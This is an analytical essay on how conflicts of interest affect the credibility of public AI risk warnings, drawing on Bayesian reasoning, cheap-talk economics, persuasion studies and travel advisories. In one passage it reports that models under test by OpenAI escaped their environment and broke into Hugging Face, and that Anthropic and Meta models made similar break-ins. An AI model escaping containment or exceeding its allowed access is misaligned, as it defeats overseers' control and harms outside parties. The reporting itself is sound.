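# How public AI risk warnings keep or lose credibility when those who issue them have conflicting interests

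## What an AI risk warning is and who issues them

An AI risk warning is a public statement that an AI system has caused, can cause or may soon cause serious harm. Companies that build AI issue many of these warnings, and governments, state testing bodies, academics and campaign groups issue others. On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They predicted that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months. They wrote that hospitals and water treatment plants were at risk and that defenders had only a "limited window" to prepare.

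Readers of that letter have to ask both whether the prediction is true and why these organisations are making it. The second question is a bit awkward for the signatories because most of the vendors on the list already sell AI security products, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) pointed out, and so does OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) also found no commitments, deadlines or specific investments in the letter. Alger's *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI's Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* (2026) collected reactions from the security trade. The sharpest came from John Gallagher of the firm Viakoo, who likened the AI companies to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". Despite his suspicion of their motive, Gallagher called the letter's technical premise sound and wanted urgent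 action.

The issuer of a warning is the company, government body or institute that makes it public. An issuer has a conflict of interest when it has a reason, other than the danger itself, to want people to believe the warning, ignore it or never hear it.

### Capabilities, incidents and forecasts

A capability warning is a claim that a model can do something dangerous. Outsiders can check it as soon as it is published, provided they get the model or the method. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The HAWK claim is very easy to check, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), because the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker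 version of the scheme, so Anthropic can share the code and anyone can test whether it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A machine-checked proof would help verify it, but a human expert would still have to confirm that the theorem matches the claim.

The public has no way to test some capability warnings. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods. They told the US government about the discoveries, and it mentioned them in its own announcement and urged a faster move to newer cryptography. Outsiders can therefore rely only on the agreement of two rival companies and of a government that consulted with them on what to disclose. The secrecy is probably right, since the methods would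 help attackers, but unfortunately it leaves the public least able to check the most dangerous capabilities.

An incident warning is a claim that something has already happened. Outsiders can check it straight away if a victim is willing to talk. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) could report Hugging Face's side as well as OpenAI's, including a count of more than 17,000 actions by the intruding models. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models during tests. Outsiders cannot check for incidents that companies kept to themselves.

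A forecast is a claim that something may happen, ideally by a stated date. Nobody can score it before that date, and without a date nobody can ever score it as wrong. Even a dated forecast can be hard to score. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Downes (2026) quoted the essay's most specific worry, that in 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". That window closes in September 2027, but Amodei's claim is about what a swarm could do, so it would not be refuted if no takeover had happened by then. Someone would have to test the models of the time.

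The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has issued a forecast that is easier to check. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure "within two years", which means by November 2028. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported the deadline as "by 2028", which on a strict reading is ten months earlier. A joint warning in June from the cyber agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand is harder to check. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". It is hard to think of an event that would prove this false. The same is true of the "potentially catastrophic risks" in Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead*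 (2026).

One issuer often makes all three sorts of claim. Within about a month, the NCSC followed its forecast with a report of actual AI-assisted attacks and then a capability warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A single document can also mix them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts AI news into incidents and hazards. Its entry *Tech Giants Warn of Surge in AI-Driven Cyberattacks, Urge Global Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies the August letter as a hazard, meaning plausible future harm. The entry's AI-generated reasoning gives no sign that attacks have caused harm yet, but its AI-generated summary mentions incidents "already reported". Readers can make a related mistake by giving a forecast more credence because it appears next to a true account of an incident.

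### The issuers and their interests

| Issuer | What pushes towards warning too much | What pushes towards warning too little |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | A dangerous model sounds like a powerful one; sales of defensive products; a hand in writing the rules; less attention to present harms | Nervous customers and investors, above all before a stock listing; government curbs on the product; criticism that silent competitors escape |
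| Governments | Budgets and powers for security agencies; fear of blame for staying silent | Economic growth that depends on AI; fear of falling behind other countries |
| Safety institutes (public bodies that test models) | A mandate and a budget that rest on there being danger to find | Need for the companies' cooperation; ministers who want good news |
| Independent researchers | Press attention, citations, grants from funders who worry about AI | Fear of looking alarmist; hopes of access to models or a job at a company |
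| Campaign groups | Donations and members, which alarm attracts | Reluctance to repeat company claims or to draw attention from harms they already campaign on |

Reporters have documented the pressures on companies and governments fairly well. The other three rows deserve less confidence because they rest mostly on inference from where those issuers get their money and access.

AI companies have reasons both to warn about risks and to play them down. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the two firms had to gain from their warnings and pointed to the US midterm elections, the coming stock listings and the chance to set the terms of their own oversight. In the same story, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of unproven threats draws attention from present ones such as military AI. But Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious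 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both firms trying to convince Wall Street that business is sound while assuring governments that their models are not an unacceptable risk. Appearing dangerous can also hurt a company's business. Anthropic had already limited access to its Mythos 5 model because of the model's hacking ability when, in June 2026, a US government directive over security risks made the company take models offline, as the news agency UNB reported.

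Outside the AI industry, companies may well have stronger incentives to stay silent about AI risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to these risks, found that most publicly acknowledge none. Those that do acknowledge risks get little credit and may attract criticism, because disclosure is not yet the norm.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that cynical explanations of company warnings are plainly false. Company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, he says, and experts without company ties worry just as much: in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similar permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. That is good evidence that the leaders' general worry is sincere and widely shared. It is much weaker evidence about a particular warning,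 such as the August letter, because a conflict of interest could still affect the timing, wording and proposed remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this problem. He is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing its own stock listing. Alexander and Karpf disagree less than their titles suggest. A conflict of interest leaves open whether the danger is real, but it makes the warning alone weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how much likelier the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not (the likelihood ratio).

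A government also contains several issuers, and a White House and a cyber agency have different things to lose. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI risks to humanity as a "HOAX", and AI has driven much of recent US growth, according to ABC News. Yet on 18 August three US security agencies warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at industrial controllers, some of them in water utilities. The NCSC combined its two-year forecast with a call for urgent investment in resilience. Among the institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency that evaluates some companies' models, began by relying on labs to submit them voluntarily. A lab that dislikes the testers' findings could presumably stop submitting its models.

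### Hits, misses and false alarms

Weather forecasters have a simple way to score warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) describes the US National Weather Service's version, which compares whether forecasters issued a warning with whether the event occurred.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: 20 | False alarm: 60 |
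| **No warning** | Miss: 5 | All clear: 915 |

The false alarm ratio is false alarms divided by all warnings issued, here 60 / (20 + 60), or 75%. The probability of detection is hits divided by all events, here 20 / (20 + 5), or 80%. The office also correctly issued no warning for 915 of 975 harmless storms, about 94%. Even a good forecaster issues many false alarms when the event is rare. The invented 75% is close to the real figure for US tornado warnings, which Trainor and colleagues put at 74% over five years. The office could lower the ratio by raising its warning threshold, the estimated probability of harm above which it warns, but it would then miss more tornadoes.

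Scoring AI warnings this way is harder. The Weather Service counts a false alarm when no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned time, so the event, place and period are all fixed beforehand. The August letter specifies none of them precisely. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the best partial check so far, which suggests the letter was perhaps half right. On 24 November the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, which fits "more widespread". It also found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Those findings fit "more sophisticated" poorly, though the attackers had become faster and cheaper to run.

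An AI risk warning can also prevent the event it predicts, whereas a tornado comes whether or not anybody hears the siren. If hospitals act on a warning about cyberattacks and the attacks then fail, a scorer who looks only at the damage will record a false alarm, even though the warning worked.

### Credibility, trust and response

Credibility is how far a given audience takes an issuer's warning as evidence that the danger is real. Trust is the broader expectation that the issuer is honest, competent and on the audience's side. An audience can find a warning credible without trusting its issuer at all. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, doubted that anyone can trust anything AI executives say, but still wanted people to believe their warnings that their technology is dangerous.

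Much of the public also seems to distrust AI's makers while fearing AI itself. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that people trust AI's makers even less than AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. These polls don't prove that the public finds the companies' warnings credible. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes Amodei's view that the public's low opinion of AI comes mainly from the fact that "ordinary people don't trust companies, governments, or the tech industry". If Amodei is right, some of the fear comes from distrust of the issuers rather than from their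 warnings.

Response is what people do after a warning, which can differ from what they believe. In the experiment in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), on using language models for health information, 384 participants who saw structured messages about the risks reported lower trust in the models than 116 who saw none (2.73 against 3.13 on average). Their confidence in deciding when to rely on a model barely changed, but confidence is self-reported, so this is suggestive at best. Trainor and colleagues got closer to behaviour by asking households what they had done within a month of a tornado warning. A county's actual false alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action but not how common they thought false alarms were, so a survey of opinions would have missed the effect.

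### Why compare travel advisories and disaster warnings

AI warnings are recent, few and hard to score, so better measurements have to come from older fields. A travel advisory is a government's official advice to its citizens on the safety of visiting a country. The government often has diplomatic or trade interests there, and advisories cover many countries over many years, so researchers can compare the advice with the actual danger and look for political bias in the difference. Disaster warnings have long records of false alarms issued to the same audiences, which let researchers look for a cry-wolf effect, where earlier false alarms weaken the response to later warnings.

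Neither travel advisories nor tornado warnings are an exact match for AI risk warnings. A foreign ministry does not create the crime it warns tourists about, and the Weather Service has no shares to sell, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic build the models they warn about and know them better than outsiders do. Evidence on distorted travel advisories therefore applies most directly to governments' AI warnings, and applying it to the companies' warnings takes further argument. The tornado evidence concerns how people respond to repeated false alarms from one familiar source. Even there, Trainor and colleagues point out, nobody officially tells the public that a warning was false, so people judge from their own experience of storms.

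## How far to discount a warning from an interested source

Ignoring a warning because its issuer has something to gain is a mistake, since people with something to sell are often right. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, the weight a listener should give the warning depends on estimates of how often the source would warn if the danger were real and how often it would warn if there were none.

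### The same warning from three sources

Suppose a listener gives some AI danger a 5% chance of being real before anyone warns about it. A neutral source, with no stake apart from the danger itself, warns in 80% of dangerous cases and, because no test is perfect, in 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe, so the neutral source gives 40 correct warnings and 95 false alarms. A listener who hears it warn should therefore raise the chance of danger from 5% to 40/135, or about 30%.

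An eager source gains from alarm, perhaps because it sells protection against the danger. Like the neutral source, it warns in 80% of dangerous cases, but it also warns in 50% of safe ones. That makes 40 correct warnings and 475 false alarms, so its warning raises the chance of danger only to about 8%.

A reluctant source is one that loses by warning, for example because customers leave. If such a source warns in 40% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones, then among 1,000 cases, 50 of them dangerous, it gives 20 correct warnings and nine or ten false alarms. Its warning therefore raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 68%.

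| Source | Warns if danger is real | Warns if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 10% | 8 | 30% | 1% |
| Eager (gains from alarm) | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 8% | 2% |
| Reluctant (loses by warning) | 40% | 1% | 40 | 68% | 3% |

The likelihood ratio gives a shortcut, because a warning multiplies the odds by the source's ratio. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, which become 8 to 19 after a warning from the neutral source, 1.6 to 19 after one from the eager source and 40 to 19 after one from the reluctant source. All the rates here are invented. For a real issuer, the listener would have to guess them from the issuer's incentives and record.

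Even the eager source's warning raises the chance a little. A warning counts against a danger only if the source warns more often in safe cases than in dangerous ones, so a source's profiting from fear doesn't show that there is nothing to fear. The discount also applies only to the warning, not to what the listener already believed. A person who starts at 30%, perhaps because of the survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, ends up at about 41% after the same eager warning that takes the first listener to 8%. Two people can therefore agree about how self-interested AI companies are and still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

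A reluctant source's silence is only weak evidence against a risk. It lowers the chance that the risk is real from 5% to about 3%, whereas a neutral source's silence lowers it to about 1%. This is a reason not to be very reassured that many large companies acknowledge no AI risks.

It is hard to tell which row of the table an AI company belongs in, because it may gain from sounding powerful and lose by frightening investors. Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be eager or reluctant to warn. An eager company warns about 17 times as often as a reluctant one (515 times in 1,000 cases, against about 30), so any warning has probably come from an eager company, and it raises the listener's estimate of the chance of danger only to about 11%. As long as the audience is unsure of a reluctant company's interests, it will discount that company's warning almost as heavily as an eager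 one's. This is why issuers look for ways to prove their interests (a later section covers disclosure and costly signals).

Extra signatories add little weight to a warning when their judgments aren't independent. If ten eager sources each looked at the evidence and decided independently whether to warn, their ten small likelihood ratios would multiply to about 110, and the chance of danger would reach 85%. But more than 100 organisations signed the same letter in August 2026, and many of them sell the same kind of product. Their judgments were far from independent, so the letter deserves little more weight than a warning from one well-informed eager source.

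### What a false alarm does to a reputation

An issuer that warns repeatedly also gives listeners evidence about what kind of source it is. Suppose a listener thinks an issuer is equally likely to be neutral or eager, and the issuer warns of a danger that turns out not to exist. If a neutral source raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases and an eager one in 50%, this false alarm is five times as likely to have come from an eager source. The listener's belief that the issuer is neutral falls from 50% to about 17%.

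Then the issuer warns again, and this time the danger is real. Its reputation stays at 17%, because a neutral source and an eager source would both have warned in 80% of such cases. This is a bit counterintuitive, since an issuer trying to recover from a false alarm would naturally point to its correct warnings. Those warnings are good evidence that it can recognise danger, but no evidence about whether it would also have warned when there was no danger.

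An issuer can regain some credibility by staying silent in safe cases. A neutral source stays silent in 90% of safe cases and an eager one in only 50%, so one such silence raises the probability that the issuer is neutral from 17% to about 26%, and three in a row raise it back above 50%. An AI company that wants people to believe its next warning might therefore benefit from announcing, plainly and often, which of its new models turned out not to be dangerous.

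A false alarm also makes the issuer's next warning less persuasive. When the listener sees a 50% chance that the issuer is neutral, a warning raises their estimate of the chance of danger to about 12%. After the false alarm, another warning raises it to only about 9%. The drop is small because this listener was already discounting the issuer's warnings heavily. A false alarm would reduce the credibility of an issuer with a spotless reputation much more.

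The example assumes that the listener knows how often each type warns, that the cases are independent, that the issuer doesn't change type, and that the outcome becomes known and the listener reads it correctly. The last assumption matters most and is the weakest for AI warnings. If a warning prevents the harm and the listener takes that for a false alarm, the issuer's figure falls from 50% to 17% when it should have stayed at 50%.

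Often the listener never sees an outcome, as with forecasts that have no date, and knows only whether the issuer warned. Because eager sources issue most warnings, a warning alone lowers the listener's probability that the issuer is honest from 50% to about 21%, while silence raises it to about 64%. The audience ends up judging issuers by how often they warn, and cannot tell an honest issuer that warns during a dangerous period from one that warns out of self-interest.

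### Why biased sources stay vague

The example also keeps the rates fixed, which ignores that an eager source may notice its listeners discounting it. Economists have studied what happens when it does notice, mostly for cheap talk, meaning statements the speaker can make without expense or penalty, whether true or false. In the founding model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender observes some quantity and sends a message to a receiver, whose action affects them both. If the two want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything. If their interests are directly opposed, the receiver learns nothing, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains. Crawford and Sobel worked out the cases in between, where the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

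Suppose the danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the issuer wants the public to react as though it were 10 points higher than it is. The issuer's exact numbers can't stay credible. If the public took them at face value, an issuer that saw 30 would say 40. The public would learn to subtract 10, and the issuer would then say 50.

Two broad words can still be credible, however. If "low" covers everything from 0 to 30 and "high" everything from 30 to 100, the public reacts to "low" as if the danger were 15, the middle of that range, and to "high" as if it were 65. An issuer that sees exactly 30 would like a reaction of 40, which is 25 points away from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. An issuer that sees 20 would like a reaction of 30 and does better with "low", since "high" would cause a much stronger reaction than it wants. The issuer therefore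 uses both words honestly, even though it is biased and the public knows it.

If the issuer's bias is one point, the public can rely on as many as seven grades of warning. At 10 points it can rely on at most two, and at 25 points or more, none. The public then ignores whatever the issuer says, and the issuer has no reason to choose its words with care. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

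This makes vague warnings slightly easier to excuse. The signatories of the August letter, who wrote of a "limited window", may have known nothing more precise. But even if they had, a precise figure from an issuer with a large stake would have told a sensible reader little more than the vague phrase did. The model also suggests that pressing a company for an exact probability helps only if there is something besides the company's word to support the number.

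The model has one sender, one message and a bias whose size everybody knows. The last assumption is the most doubtful for AI warnings, since people disagree even about which way the companies' interests bias them.

### Building credibility and spending it

Issuers who expect to speak again have a reason to be more honest than if they spoke only once. In Sobel (1985), *A Theory of Credibility*, one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and the other party becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also described when that party benefits from exploiting its reputation.

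In the running example, suppose the listener starts out thinking an issuer 50% likely to be neutral. If the issuer stays quiet in four safe cases, the listener raises that figure to 91%, and the issuer's next warning raises the listener's estimate of the chance of danger to about 24%, twice the effect it would have had at the start. An eager issuer could therefore stay quiet four times on purpose and then issue a false warning when it would benefit most. Even after the warning was exposed as false, the listener would still think the issuer 68% likely to be neutral. The listener is misled because it assumes that an eager source warns at the same rate every time.

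Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how governments manage intelligence sources over time, write that in models of this kind trust-building typically comes first and exploitation later. A good record is therefore weaker evidence that a warning is true when the issuer has an unusually large stake. A company's good behavior when less depended on it is a poor reason to trust its warnings while it is preparing a stock listing or while a legislature is writing the rules for its products.

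An insider's lies are also harder to detect if honest insiders often make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to people whose private information is good but imperfect, such as company insiders and financial gurus. When an announcement proves wrong, the public can't tell whether the insider lied or was unlucky. An opportunist can therefore mislead the market repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

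AI companies look a lot like these insiders. They see their own unreleased models before anyone else does, and honest people inside them will often be wrong about what a model will be able to do a year later. A failed forecast from an AI company is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, which leaves a dishonest forecaster fairly safe from exposure. Bénabou and Laroque worked out what an opportunist could get away with, not how many opportunists there are, so their work doesn't show that any company misleads people in this way.

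### Honest advisers who hold back

Reputation can also distort what honest people say. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who gets a tip, right more often than not, about whether the truth is 0 or 1. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always wants to push the decision towards 1. The decision maker doesn't know which kind of adviser they have. After the decision, the truth comes out, the decision maker revises their opinion of the adviser, and the two play a second round.

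In the second and last round, advisers no longer have a reputation to protect, so the good adviser reports the tip truthfully and the bad adviser says 1 regardless. Suppose the tip is right 80% of the time and the decision maker thinks the two kinds of adviser equally likely. Hearing 1 then raises the decision maker's confidence that 1 is correct from 50% to only 60%. If they knew the adviser was good, their confidence would rise to 80%. Advisers therefore benefit from being thought good at the start of that round.

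In the first round, bad advisers say 1 more often than good ones do, so anyone who says 1 loses reputation. Morris shows that this happens even when 1 turns out to be true, though the size of the loss differs. A good adviser therefore has a reason to say 0 even when her own tip is 1, because she wants the decision maker to listen to her next time. If she cares enough about the next time, the first-round advice conveys no information.

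The running example avoided this result only because neutral and eager sources warned equally often when the danger was real. If eager sources warned in 95% of dangerous cases instead of 80%, a correct warning would lower the probability that its issuer is neutral from 50% to about 46%.

Morris gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. She recommends it anyway so that policymakers won't think she is racist and ignore her other advice. An academic who finds a moderately worrying flaw in an AI system faces a similar choice if policymakers suspect AI safety researchers of hype. She may keep quiet about it so that they will listen when she finds something worse. If listeners then discount the warnings she does make because they think people in her field exaggerate, they are correcting for hype she has already removed.

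Concern for reputation can also encourage warnings. People who suspect researchers of covering for the industry will distrust a reassuring message, which gives an honest adviser a reason to sound more worried than she is. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, also found circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the suspect position for the sake of their reputations. Morris does not conclude that listeners should ignore reputation. It restrains bad advisers and helps to identify them, and these benefits can outweigh the loss of the honest advice it suppresses, though they do not always.

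### How people treat speakers who argue against their interest

In the invented example, the reluctant source's warning was worth far more than the eager one's. Psychologists have tested whether real audiences adjust in this way. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published a well-known early experiment in 1966, which a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* recounts. The speaker, a criminal, persuaded people when he argued for tougher treatment of criminals but not when he argued for softer treatment.

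*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes in detail a more informative test that Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken designed in 1978. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change slowly and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers wrote the story so that readers started out neutral. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Some readers learned that he had worked with industry, and others that he had worked with environmentalists. The researchers also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who lived off tourism.

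Readers found the lawyer more persuasive when his speech went against what they expected from his past or his audience. They apparently reasoned that if neither explained his position, the facts probably did. A lawyer who repeated the views of his old allies seemed sincere but one-sided, while one who told the crowd what it wanted to hear seemed insincere.

That distinction matters for the dispute about whether AI executives mean what they say. Alexander's evidence that company leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies is a good answer to the charge that they tell audiences what suits them, but a much weaker answer to the worry that they are sincere but blinkered. People who believe that AI will be enormously powerful are more likely than others to found AI companies, and they may sincerely warn in many safe cases, even in as many as the 50% in which the eager source warned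 in the earlier example.

Wood's own follow-up gives less support for a large effect on opinions. She gave 288 women students the transcript of an interview with "Jim H." Some knew that he had earlier taken a strong stand for or against unlimited free speech, and others knew nothing about him. Jim then argued against the reader's own view on restricting pornography on campus. A separate group confirmed that people had clear expectations of him. Asked how likely he was to take each position, they rated the one that matched his past at 12.0 on a 15-point scale and the opposite one at 4.1.

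Readers judged Jim less biased and more responsive to the evidence when he went against his past, though no more sincere. But the effect on their opinions was only marginal, and neither the predictable Jim nor the surprising one differed reliably from the Jim without a history. The thesis is also inconsistent about the direction of this effect, since readers moved more towards the predictable Jim according to the results section and more towards the surprising one according to the discussion. One is presumably a slip, but the effect is too weak to deserve much weight either way. Wood also cites earlier work by Koeske and Crano, in which a speaker who said the expected thing lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as one people had no expectations about.

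These studies suggest that people readily notice bias and rate speakers accordingly, but adjust their own opinions less reliably. None of the studies can show whether people discount by the right amount, since nobody could calculate the right amount for Jim H. The participants were also reading about fictional speakers with an obvious interest, whereas audiences for AI warnings disagree about where the interest lies. When an AI company calls its own model dangerous, someone who thinks first of nervous customers will see the company as arguing against its interest, while someone who thinks first of hype will see advertising. The same habit of weighing a speaker's interest would therefore make the first person more likely to believe the warning and the second less likely.

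*Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2002) suggests that speakers gain extra trust only when they act against their own individual interest, not when they act against the interest of a group they belong to. If that holds for AI warnings, an engineer who gives up a well-paid job to warn about a model should gain more trust than a company that makes a statement unwelcome to its industry. This is an extrapolation, as the experiments weren't about AI.

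Readers may also discount a warning less as time passes. Hovland and Weiss (1951) examined the sleeper effect, an earlier finding that some messages have more influence after a while than at first. One proposed explanation is that listeners who suspect the communicator's motives resist the claim at first, but later remember it better than they remember who made it. If so, a reader who dismissed a company's prediction in August could partly believe it by November without any new evidence.

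### When the motive stops mattering

Many people object to discounting a warning because its source has an interest in it. They say that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it or why, and that talk about motives is an excuse for not answering it. They are right whenever the listener can check the argument, as with Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme. If the attack recovers the keys, the company's commercial interests have no bearing on whether HAWK is weak.

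Suppose a listener can check a warning with a test that 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones pass. If the claim passes, the chance that it is true rises to about 89% if the warning came from the neutral source and about 62% if it came from the eager one, so the source still matters, though less than before. With a test that 99.9% of true claims and only 0.1% of false ones pass, the chance is close to 99% or higher for both sources, and the listener can ignore who gave the warning.

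Without a test, the listener has only the issuer's word, and its worth depends on the circumstances in which the issuer would give it. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI about weaknesses in cryptography is a warning of this kind. The companies have given the public a report but no argument to evaluate, so a reader who asks about their motives isn't dodging an argument.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) treats two kinds of economic model as ends of a continuum. In models of verifiable information, people can withhold facts but can't lie about them, while in models of cheap talk they can say anything. Most AI warnings seem to fall between the two, because a company that falsely claimed a capability would risk exposure by staff or customers.

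An issuer's motive still matters somewhat even for the warnings that are easiest to verify, because the issuer chooses what to reveal. A company could publish the attacks in which its model succeeded and leave out the failures. Each published attack would be real, but a reader who concluded that the model usually succeeds could be badly wrong. Normally a listener could also treat silence as a sign that an issuer lacks proof, since an issuer with proof that helped its case would be expected to show it. That inference is much weaker for dangerous capabilities, because an honest company would have a good reason to keep the details secret and a dishonest one could give the same reason.

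Many warnings mix argument with testimony, and readers can treat the two separately. Amodei's call for slower AI development gives reasons why a pause would be useful, which readers can judge regardless of Anthropic's position in the race. The discount applies to the parts of his case that depend on what Anthropic has seen inside its own models.

But most people won't check even what they could. In an experiment in Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), students read a message with two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable speaker. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their minds more when they read six arguments, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss a different topic were influenced by the speaker's likability instead. Likability isn't the same as a conflict of interest, but people probably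 use both as shortcuts in a similar way. A hospital's security chief who has to decide this week whether to take a system offline has good reason to study the evidence in a warning about cyberattacks. Most people who see the headline have no such reason, and are likely to go by what they think of the company that issued the warning.

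## How politics and economic pushback bend travel advisories

Most tourists can't check their government's advice about a country they have never visited, so they have to trust the officials who write it. But those officials know that a warning will offend the country it names.

### Who writes an advisory and who can change it

The US State Department gives every country a level from 1 to 4: exercise normal precautions, exercise increased caution, reconsider travel, and do not travel. According to The Week's *This is what you should know about State Department travel advisories*, officials review Level 1 and 2 advisories at least once a year and Level 3 and 4 advisories at least every six months. The department says it does this "without regard to bilateral political or economic considerations".

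*Consular Information Program* (US State Department, 2012), a chapter of the department's internal manual that predates the four levels, describes the process. Information comes from embassies, intelligence agencies, allies and open sources. Officials ask whether a threat is credible, whether it is specific (aimed at a certain person or group, or tied to a time and place), and whether people could avoid it by taking precautions. If a threat to Americans in general is credible, specific and hard to avoid, the embassy sends out a public message, and the department may add a warning for the whole country.

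The consular bureau, which looks after citizens abroad, manages these warnings. Before publishing one, it needs the agreement of a senior official in the regional bureau that handles relations with the country. It also needs clearance from the press office and the offices of three of the department's most senior officials, including the Under Secretary for Political Affairs. If bureaus disagree, that under secretary or the Under Secretary for Management usually decides. Foreign policy can influence a warning at any of these points, most obviously at the regional bureau, whose staff have to maintain good relations with the government that the warning will displease.

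The department has tried to limit this. After a 2003 review, officials were to check the documents for "political statements", and the head of the consular bureau was to have the final say on wording. That should catch political language in a warning, but it doesn't help when somebody delays a warning for a month or talks the consular bureau out of issuing one, because then there is no text to check.

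Foreign governments have no formal say in the warnings. The manual forbids diplomats to negotiate over a warning, and suggests telling resentful officials that US law requires the government to share such information. This explanation is useful because officials have little reason to pressure diplomats who have no choice. But it slightly exaggerates the legal requirement, since according to the same chapter no statute mandates the programme as a whole.

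Canada uses four similar levels. Babey (2019), in *The Politics of Travel Advisories*, notes that a government spokesperson admitted there was no formula for choosing between them, and argues that this leaves room for mistakes and political influence. Outside checks are weak. The UN World Tourism Organization's ethics code says travel advice should be "strictly proportionate" to the risk, but Canada left the organisation in 2012. Even before that, according to Babey, the committee that monitors the code paid no attention to whether advisories were justified.

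### Do friends get milder advice?

Babey looked for bias in Canada's travel advice by comparing it with the Global Terrorism Index, which ranks countries by attacks, deaths, injuries and property damage over five years. In January 2019 he listed every country for which the advice mentioned terrorism and noted its advice level and its rank on the index. Where the two didn't match, he looked for another reason, such as crime or disease. If he found none, he asked whether Canada's relations with the country could explain the mismatch.

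Most of Canada's advice matched the index, and every country it told its citizens to avoid entirely ranked high. Babey examined two exceptions closely. Canada advised against non-essential travel to Mauritania because of terrorism, although the index put the impact of terrorism there near zero. Canada's trade with Mauritania came to only 14.9 million Canadian dollars in 2016, so Babey saw no political motive and attributed the advice to error. The United States ranked 20th, just above Mali (22nd) and Niger (23rd), which Canadians were told to avoid entirely. Yet Canada gave the US its lowest warning level, which means roughly as safe as Canada, even though Canada ranked 57th. Babey concluded that Canada was lenient because it depends on the US for trade and defence.

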